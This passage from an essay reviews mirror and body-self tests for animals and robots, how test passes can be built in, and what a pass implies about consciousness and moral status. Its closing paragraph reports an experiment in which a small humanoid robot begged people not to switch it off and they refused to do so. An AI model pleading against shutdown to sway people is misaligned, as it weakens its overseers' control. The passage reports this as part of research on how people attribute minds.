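Training raises the same issue, because a pass means less the more closely the process that shaped the behaviour resembled the test. The trained monkeys' passes meant more than the trained pigeons' because the monkeys also used the mirror in ways nobody had taught them. If a robot learned the shape of its body to pick things up, and then passed a test its makers had never considered, its pass would mean about as much as those of Gallup's chimpanzees.

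Large language models have probably processed many written descriptions of the mark test, even if their makers never trained them for it. A model that identifies the figure in the mirror as itself may therefore only be reproducing those descriptions. A test for such a model should depend on what it does with unfamiliar sensor readings, not on whether it produces the right words.

### Human-likeness is a separate question

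Engineers sometimes build a robotic self to learn about the human one. In *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self*, Forch and Hamker (2021) warn that building a robotic self is not the same as understanding the human one. They argue that a robot can explain how people do something only if it has the same goal, pursues it with the same kind of algorithm, and does so under similar conditions. The conditions matter because many algorithms can reach the same goal in a quiet laboratory but behave differently when time is short, memory is limited or the system itself is noisy.

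In one of their examples, people's sense of agency decreases when an action is harder to choose, even if its outcome is just as predictable. A comparator that only checks predictions against outcomes would not show this decrease. A robot with this comparator might therefore identify its own actions well but still be a poor model of how people identify theirs.

Forch and Hamker also point out that engineers tend to build these robots for one narrow task, and so risk fitting the model to the task. Testing a robot only on the behaviours used to build and train it doesn't critically test any theory. Forch and Hamker would prefer to give robots general tasks in the real world and see whether a behaviour such as damping self-caused sensations develops because it is useful. Researchers could then compare the conditions under which it appears with those in humans. This would take a lot of resources,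 and in 2021 they thought it might push the limits of what computers could do.

Their argument also works in the other direction. If a robot can be a working self without resembling the human one, then a lack of resemblance doesn't show that it has no minimal self in the functional sense. If a robot has very accurate joint sensors, its estimate of where its hand is might not drift towards a rubber hand at all. The robot would then be a bad model of a person in the rubber-hand illusion, even though its estimate would be more accurate than a person's. Researchers therefore need to decide whether they are scoring human-likeness or the ability to keep track of a body.

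### How readily people see a self

Human observers' impressions are not a reliable measure either. In Alan Turing's test, a person converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. Butz and colleagues object that the test measures whether people attribute intelligence to the machine, or how human it seems, and they think movement-based versions have the same flaw.

People attribute life, and even personhood, to things on very little evidence. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants watched a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. All but one described the shapes as living things, and most described them as people.

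Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, looked for the cues responsible. They used robots that didn't look like people. In each of five experiments, participants watched five short videos of a robot that showed a certain cue and five of a robot that didn't, then filled in questionnaires about both. The cues were:

- having an effect on the surroundings;
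- reaching the same goal in different ways;
- acting efficiently;
- learning from experience;
- adjusting to the context.

Each cue was enough to make people attribute more selfhood to the robot. It also raised their ratings of most other characteristics, which Pohl and colleagues compare to a halo effect. Participants saw the two kinds of robot alternately, so the contrast may have made the cue more noticeable than it would be in ordinary life. Pohl and colleagues were studying the everyday idea of a self and don't claim that any of the robots had a self.

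A robot's ability to recognise itself in a mirror may have a similar effect. The Stockholm School of Economics describes a study of how people react to a service robot with or without this ability, and reports that their reactions fit the idea that it indicates a more advanced mind.

Scientists are presumably prone to this too. A headline writer who calls an animal or robot self-aware because it passed one test has inferred the whole from a part in the same way. Researchers can protect the scoring by deciding beforehand which movements count and having someone score the videos without knowing the condition, as Wada and colleagues did with their mice.

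### Making a pass harder to build in

The simplest remedy is to keep the test secret. Independent testers would choose the task only after the engineers had finished the robot and handed it over. If this reduced the chance of a robot passing without the capacity from 0.9 to 0.1, and a robot with the capacity had a 0.6 chance of passing, a pass would raise the illustrative probability that the robot has the capacity from 0.2 to 0.6. The task has to be kept secret from the designers as well as the robot, because designers who know the task can prepare the robot for it. Once the testers publish the task, they need another one for the next robot.

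Transfer tests, which Khvatov asks for in animals, serve part of the same purpose. The levels in *MirrorBench* do something similar by varying the instructions. Two of the smaller models sometimes scored higher with less help, which suggests that their scores didn't measure real understanding of mirrors.

Another remedy is to give one unchanged system many tests. Butz and colleagues think a robot whose model generalised across all the experiments on the minimal self would be a stronger model of the human minimal self. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025) takes a small step in this direction with nine general settings and four mirror tasks. In the mirror tasks, the system has to find both the original bodies and their reflections in a simulated room with a mirror at a random place and angle. But all these tasks involve finding bodies, so they are more alike than a mark test, a gap test and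 a rubber-hand experiment would be.

Engineers could still defeat a varied set of tests by giving one robot a separate program for each test. Five passes, each as uninformative as the one in the table, would raise the probability only from 0.2 to about 0.25, even if an observer treated them as independent.

Testers could detect such a collection of programs by damaging or replacing the robot's self-model. If a robot uses one model of its body for many purposes, swapping that model for a bulkier robot's should make it avoid gaps it could fit through and stay too far from obstacles, but still sort coloured blocks as well as before. These specific mistakes would be stronger evidence than a general breakdown, which could have many causes. By contrast, deleting the stored picture from Winfield's robot would make it fail the mirror test but change nothing else.

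Researchers can change a tortoise's body and let its nervous system adjust, as in the example of the juvenile in its frame. They can change a robot's body too, so this method is easier to use on both animals and robots than swapping self-models, which can't be done with tortoises.

### Profiles in place of a score

A single pass mark is a poor way to compare a dog with a fish, let alone with a robot. Khvatov would replace it with a profile that lists each kind of self-representation separately, with the senses involved and the strength of the evidence. He rejects a universal numerical index because bodies, senses and ways of life differ too much.

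Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, make a similar proposal for consciousness. Their five dimensions are the richness of perception, the richness of evaluation, integration at one time, integration across time, and self-consciousness. Each species has its own profile across these dimensions, and no single scale ranks all species. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a later scheme by Dung and Albert Newen with ten dimensions. It separates strong indicators from weak ones, which count only when several are present or when they are present to a high degree.

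Profiles help limit the halo effect, because a good result on one dimension doesn't count as a result on the others. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* proposes using profiles to study how unevenly ordinary people weigh different cues. Profiles also make it easier to see where a comparison is possible. For example, a robot that predicts its reach accurately but has no model of its weight has something in common with an animal on reach but not on weight.

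Profiles do not answer the built-to-pass objection, however, because an engineer can write a separate program for each test. Gaps in a profile are also hard to interpret. A species may never take its weight into account because of its ecology or its nervous system, whereas a robot may lack the ability only because nobody had a reason to build it in. A robot's profile should therefore record, beside each result, whether its makers had that test in mind.

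The tests should also be graded. In *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, Dung (2022) lists eight features that a good test should have, and argues that passing a test is stronger evidence of consciousness when the test has more of these features. Researchers could grade tests of a minimal self the same way.

### Khvatov's conditions applied to one robot

The humanoid that reaches for a sticker on its face shows how an animal standard works on a machine. In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann and Outrata (2020) tested the system on two versions of Nao, a small commercial robot. Khvatov's six conditions for animals give a mixed result when applied to it.

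| Condition | Application to the Nao robot | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters can identify and vary a fact about the body | They can put the sticker on different parts of the face | Met |
| Behaviour depends on how that fact relates to the surroundings | The reach matches the sticker's place in the mirror, but a sticker on a second robot might also trigger it | Partly met |
| The subject anticipates the outcome | The robot selects a place before it touches its face | Met |
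| The subject gathers information before it commits itself | A badly predicted patch in the image triggers the reach directly, with no separate check | Not met |
| The behaviour carries over to new situations | A sticker of another colour should work, but one on the chest probably wouldn't, because the robot has learned to reach for its face | Partly met |
| Controls exclude simpler explanations | The built-in link between an unexpected patch and a reach explains the result | Not met |

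This is weak evidence of minimal self-related awareness by Khvatov's grading, because a simpler explanation accounts for the whole performance. He had animals in mind, and his list of simpler explanations doesn't include a designer who programmed the response into the subject. The closest item on the list is training, which leads him to discount a mark test in the same way.

The program supports a more favourable judgement because it shows that the robot uses a learned map of its own face to convert a location in the image into an arm movement. A fact about the robot's body therefore guides its action, which is what Khvatov means by self-representation in the broad sense. The engineers didn't need the mirror test to know this, but an animal researcher couldn't have established it from a video alone.

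### A task for macaques and robots

Butz and colleagues' task with three arms and a hammer could become a shared test for animals and robots. They based it on problem-solving in apes, and macaques have already learned to reach with a hidden arm while watching a virtual one. As in the original task, the subject would have to find its own arm among the three and withdraw it only when it was under the hammer.

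Simply counting correct responses would give misleading scores. Suppose the hammer appears equally often over each arm.

| Strategy | Withdraws when the hammer is over its own arm | Withdraws when it is over another arm | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always withdraw | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Never withdraw | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Treat a random arm as its own | 33% | 33% | 56% |
| Identify its own arm | 100% | 0% | 100% |

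A subject that never moved would be right two-thirds of the time, more often than one that guessed. Testers should therefore subtract the second column of percentages from the first. The difference is zero for all three strategies that ignore which arm is the subject's own, and 100 points for a subject that always identifies it.

A fair version would need several other rules:

1. **Prepare both subjects in the same way.** The macaque and the robot practise with one virtual arm and learn to withdraw it from the hammer, with a harmless puff of air if they are too slow. Neither sees three arms before the test, and the robot's makers don't know that the test will include them.
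2. **Make their senses comparable.** Testers add noise to the robot's joint readings until it points to its hidden hand about as inaccurately as the macaque.
3. **Use moving decoys.** As in the cursor tests, one fake arm replays the subject's own earlier movements, and the other moves its finger in the opposite direction whenever the subject moves.
4. **Score the first trials separately.** Later success may only show that the subject has learned from the puffs of air.
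5. **Change the details.** The testers rearrange the arms, replace the hammer with another threat, and fix the finger in place so that the subject has to move its wrist instead.
6. **Disturb the feedback.** If the subject identifies its arm by comparing its movements with the picture, a delay between them should make it worse at choosing when to withdraw, but no worse at noticing the hammer.

Testers should also publish how each subject came to move its finger. A macaque that starts to do so in the first few trials has worked out more than a robot with a built-in instruction to move its finger, even if their scores are equal.

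## What a pass would say about consciousness and moral status

A mark test or a gap test, however well controlled, bears directly only on whether a fish represents itself. Whether the fish has experiences and whether it matters morally are separate questions, though people who hear that a fish is self-aware may assume that it has feelings and deserves better treatment.

### Two meanings of "consciousness"

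The philosophers Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, trace much of the confusion to the word "consciousness". In everyday speech it often means the ability to reflect on one's own mind, but philosophers usually mean any subjective experience, such as smelling fresh bread. Someone with the everyday meaning in mind will naturally take the mirror test for a test of consciousness. In the philosophers' sense, though, an animal could be conscious of pain without ever thinking about itself.

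Browning and Veit follow Birch and colleagues in treating self-awareness as one dimension of consciousness. All self-aware animals are therefore conscious, but some conscious animals may not be self-aware, so failing a self test doesn't show that an animal feels nothing.

Passing one of these tests does not show that an animal is conscious. Browning and Veit define self-awareness as the *experience* of a self, which requires consciousness, but the tests detect something less. The Nao robot uses a map of its face to guide its arm to a sticker there, and few people would conclude that it feels anything. Before researchers could treat a pass as self-awareness in Browning and Veit's sense, they would have to show that the subject has experiences, which is what they wanted to use the test to find out.

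### Whether every experience has a self in it

Phenomenologists infer a self from experience. For Zahavi, the minimal self is the subjectivity of any experience, so an animal with a toothache has a minimal self whether or not it passes the mirror test. But this argument gives no reason to think that a system that keeps track of its own body also has experiences.

Critics can also accept that every experience belongs to someone without accepting that it includes any awareness of its owner. Every dent is in some surface, but it doesn't represent that surface. Browning and Veit allow for this, since they say that consciousness need not involve the experience of a self. A phenomenologist could reply that a toothache nobody felt would not be a toothache, and that "for-me-ness" means no more than this. That reply is hard to reject, but if "for-me-ness" means only this, finding a minimal self in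 an animal would add nothing to finding that the animal has experiences.

### The world from where the bee is

The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein start from a mechanism. In *What is it like to be a bee?* (2018), they note that everyone agrees bees perform impressive computations, and ask whether bees also feel. Their original argument, from 2016, built on Bjorn Merker's theory that the basis of experience in vertebrates lies below the cortex, in midbrain structures that combine information from the senses into a model of the animal moving through its surroundings. They argued that parts of the insect brain do a similar job, so insects probably have experiences too.

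In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) admit that this was a loose generalisation and offer a more detailed account. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to fly home. The best choice changes with her hunger and the needs of her colony. To compare her options, her brain has to put very different kinds of information into a common form. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface. It combines sensory input, the state of the body and remembered values, and estimates what each action is worth.

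Two parts of the insect brain do this together. The central complex corrects for the insect's own movement, partly using an efference copy, and keeps track of its heading. The mushroom bodies store what the insect has learned about good and bad things, and hunger changes their output, so signs of food attract the insect only when it is hungry. The insect thus has a world arranged around its own position, in which things are attractive or aversive to it. Klein and Barron think these are the basic features of subjective experience.

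They think the insect represents the world from its own position but doesn't have to represent itself as a self, much as a photograph has a point of view without showing the camera. On this theory, an animal could have experiences and still fail every mirror, scent and gap test.

Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in certain kinds of brain structure is sufficient for consciousness, and then try to describe what those structures do. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who explained why some genes are inherited together by their positions on chromosomes, long before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. This is a sensible way to do research, but the comparison makes their theory seem easier to test than it is. Morgan could check his predictions by counting offspring, but nobody can check directly whether a bee feels anything.

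Other critics dispute the assumption itself. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that human experience depends on the cerebral cortex. If so, a resemblance between an insect's brain and a human midbrain is little evidence that the insect is conscious. The paper allows that an animal without a cortex could be conscious, but it looks for the kinds of computation that the cortex performs, and it finds the evidence for insect sentience underwhelming.

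A more awkward objection comes from robotics. Cruse and Schilling (2016) wrote that reaCog, an artificial neural network they had built, should have subjective experience by Barron and Klein's criterion because it contains a model of the agent in its environment. They found some signs that reaCog could make information available for use and monitor itself, which people associate with consciousness. But they found no basis for inferring experience, because nobody knows what neural activity produces experience. In *Avoid the hard problem*, Schilling and Cruse (2016) regard the use of mental simulation for prediction as a crucial step in itself, which researchers can study without settling the question of experience.

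In *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse* (2016), Klein and Barron deny that they simply define experience as a type of integrated information processing. Their later theory adds that a system must solve the bee's problem in the right way. They think room-cleaning robots don't, although these robots move, locate themselves and map rooms. They think the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose drives mostly inhibit one another in parallel without being converted into a common form, probably doesn't either. But they say the exact computation is still unknown, so they can give reasons to doubt that a particular robot qualifies but can't say what a robot would need to qualify. They leave open whether any machine could.

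### Mirrors and the New York Declaration

Some researchers treat signs of a self as only one kind of evidence of consciousness among several. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* considers the distinction between self and other alongside attention, prediction, sleep and emotion. None of these formally demonstrates consciousness, but together they can strengthen the case for it, ideally when researchers find all of them in the same species.

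The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness relies on the same kind of reasoning. According to Klein and Barron, it collects proposed behavioural markers of experience without relying on a theory of how experience arises. On this approach, a wrasse scraping its throat at a mirror is one marker, which can add to the case that fish are conscious but can't establish it.

The New York Declaration's scope also shows that mirror self-recognition is not a requirement. The earlier Cambridge Declaration of 2012 recognised consciousness in all mammals and birds and allowed for it in many other creatures, including octopuses. The New York Declaration accepts a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, "including, at minimum, cephalopod molluscs, decapod crustaceans and insects". The vertebrates include great tits and ball pythons, which have failed self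 tests. A "realistic possibility" is a much weaker claim than a finding that these animals are conscious.

### Robots that have the mechanisms

Butz and colleagues set experience aside when they define a functional minimal self, but they suggest that the second, monitoring level of their double comparator might produce subjective ownership and agency in people. They also say that current models cannot directly address human experience in a synthetic self. A robot could therefore have a version of this monitoring level without its builders knowing whether it had a feeling of ownership.

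The psychologist Shogo Tanaka goes further and denies that such mechanisms amount to a minimal self. In *Aidification of the self*, he discusses Alter3, the robot that seemed to show a rubber-hand effect. When connected to the language model GPT-4, the robot also correctly judged whether movements in a mirror came from its own commands. Tanaka argues that the "mineness" of a minimal self accompanies every experience, so owning a body is only part of it. He adds that the robot explicitly judged its movements, which differs from the unreflective sense of agency a person has while reaching for a cup.

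Tanaka's second point applies equally to the chimpanzee that picks out its own cursor. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the tests can establish a minimal self in his sense, but it isn't evidence that Alter3 lacks one.

Tanaka concludes that researchers should stop looking for a minimal self inside robots and study how a reflective self might develop between a robot and other people. You can see your own hands, but your face is mainly something that others see, so he thinks recognising it in a mirror depends on learning to take their point of view. The title of his essay comes from *aida*, a Japanese word for the space or relationship between things.

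Tanaka illustrates what he thinks is missing with a video of Ameca, another talking humanoid. When a person told it "You stink", it paused and then objected that the remark was inappropriate. A human might have sniffed to check. Tanaka takes this as a sign that Ameca did not connect "you" with its own body, though he acknowledges that it is a single example. An engineer could also add a rule that makes a robot inspect itself after an insult, which would change its behaviour without showing whether it experiences anything.

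Other accounts tie selfhood to a living body. *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* (Smith and Schillaci, 2021), an exchange between an artist and a roboticist, describes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's proposal that the self begins with a "protoself", which represents vital information, or primordial feelings, about the state of the body. This is the basis for a self that represents interactions with other things, and then for an autobiographical self with memories and an imagined future. On this view, a robot that has learned the exact shape of its arm has skipped the first step, because the arm's shape has nothing to do with staying alive.

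But Winfield's recharging robot monitors its own condition too, so defenders of the biological view have to explain why hunger can be the beginning of a self when a low battery can't. One answer is that an animal that doesn't eat will die, whereas a robot with a flat battery can restart unharmed. This difference is real, but it remains unclear why experience should depend on it.

### What gives an animal moral standing

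Browning and Veit side with Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, who base moral status on the capacity to suffer. On this view, pain matters because it matters to the animal that feels it, whether or not the animal can think of the pain as its own. They contrast this with an argument, influenced by Thomas Aquinas, that animal suffering is not a real problem because animals do not experience it rationally. They answer that this standard would also exclude some human beings, whose suffering nearly everyone thinks matters.

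Not every experience involves suffering. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Do Insects Have Consciousness and Ego?*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith told The New York Times that insect consciousness was plausible but insects probably can't feel pain. If he is right, a bee may have a point of view without being able to suffer in the way that concerns Bentham and Singer.

Self-awareness may still affect *how much* an animal matters. Browning and Veit describe a hybrid view, which they associate with the philosopher Jeff McMahan, that every sentient creature's welfare deserves protection and that persons, by which they mean individuals with a lasting sense of self and goals over time, have special rights. Such individuals may suffer from shame, guilt or hopelessness as well as pain. They may also lose more when they die, because death ends their plans as well as depriving them of future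 pleasures.

These extra harms require much more than a minimal self. Death can thwart an animal's plans only if the animal has some idea of its own future, and shame seems to require an idea of how one appears to others. Browning and Veit themselves think that the most basic bodily self-awareness is unlikely to be of much interest to people asking about suffering.

Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, was the only one of the three elephants in Plotnik's experiment to pass the mark test. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project asked a New York court to release her to a sanctuary, arguing that she was autonomous and cognitively complex. She lost the case in 2022 by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that habeas corpus, the legal protection against unlawful detention, applies only to humans. An orangutan named Sandra had won a similar case in Argentina.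 If an elephant's claim to freedom depended on passing the mark test, the other two elephants would have a weaker claim than Happy, though nothing suggests that they minded captivity less.

Metzinger ties suffering more closely to the self. As Smith and Schillaci explain, he thinks that people's ability to suffer depends on a conscious model of themselves. He concludes that it would be immoral to build machines with a similar model, because bad design could make them suffer and copying could multiply the suffering without limit. Smith, the artist, objects that the same reasoning would imply that people shouldn't have children. Metzinger's warning concerns *conscious* self-models, so it applies to a robot arm that has learned its own shape only if the arm is conscious of what it has learned.

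Joanna Bryson argues against moral obligations to machines on practical grounds. People have limited care and resources, she says, and should devote them to humans and animals. That is a reason not to build machines that might suffer, but it would hardly justify ignoring a machine that did suffer.

### Failing every test, or passing them all

Suppose a crab ignores its reflection, treats its own scent like any other and keeps getting stuck in holes that are too small for it. If the tests suit its senses, these failures are evidence that it makes little use of facts about its body when choosing what to do. They are hardly evidence that it feels no pain, because neither Zahavi's account nor Klein and Barron's requires a conscious animal to pass such tests.

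Even under higher-order theories of consciousness, mirror tests are less relevant than tests of confidence and memory. In the version by Peter Carruthers that Smith and Schillaci quote, a mental state is conscious only if the subject is aware of it or could be, and a mark on the shell isn't a mental state. To find out whether an animal feels pain, researchers look for other evidence, such as nerve endings that respond to damage, pathways from them to the brain, and an ability to learn to avoid whatever caused the damage.

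If a robot passed every self test, that would be only weak evidence that it feels anything, even if nobody built it to pass and its success were strong evidence that it represents itself. The evidence would be stronger if the robot passed by using a mechanism that we have separate reason to connect with experience. The criteria for pain don't help much either, because an engineer can install damage sensors, connect them to a central processor and program the robot to avoid whatever sets them off.

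Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, argues that we have no empirical method for deciding which other species are conscious, and that theories disagree about whether consciousness requires particular neural structures. This disagreement matters even more for robots, which have no neurons. People's sympathies won't settle whether a robot is conscious. In one experiment that Schillaci mentions, participants refused to switch off a small humanoid robot when it begged them not to, but a robot can be programmed to beg whether or not it has a model of its own body, and whether or not being switched off would be bad for it.
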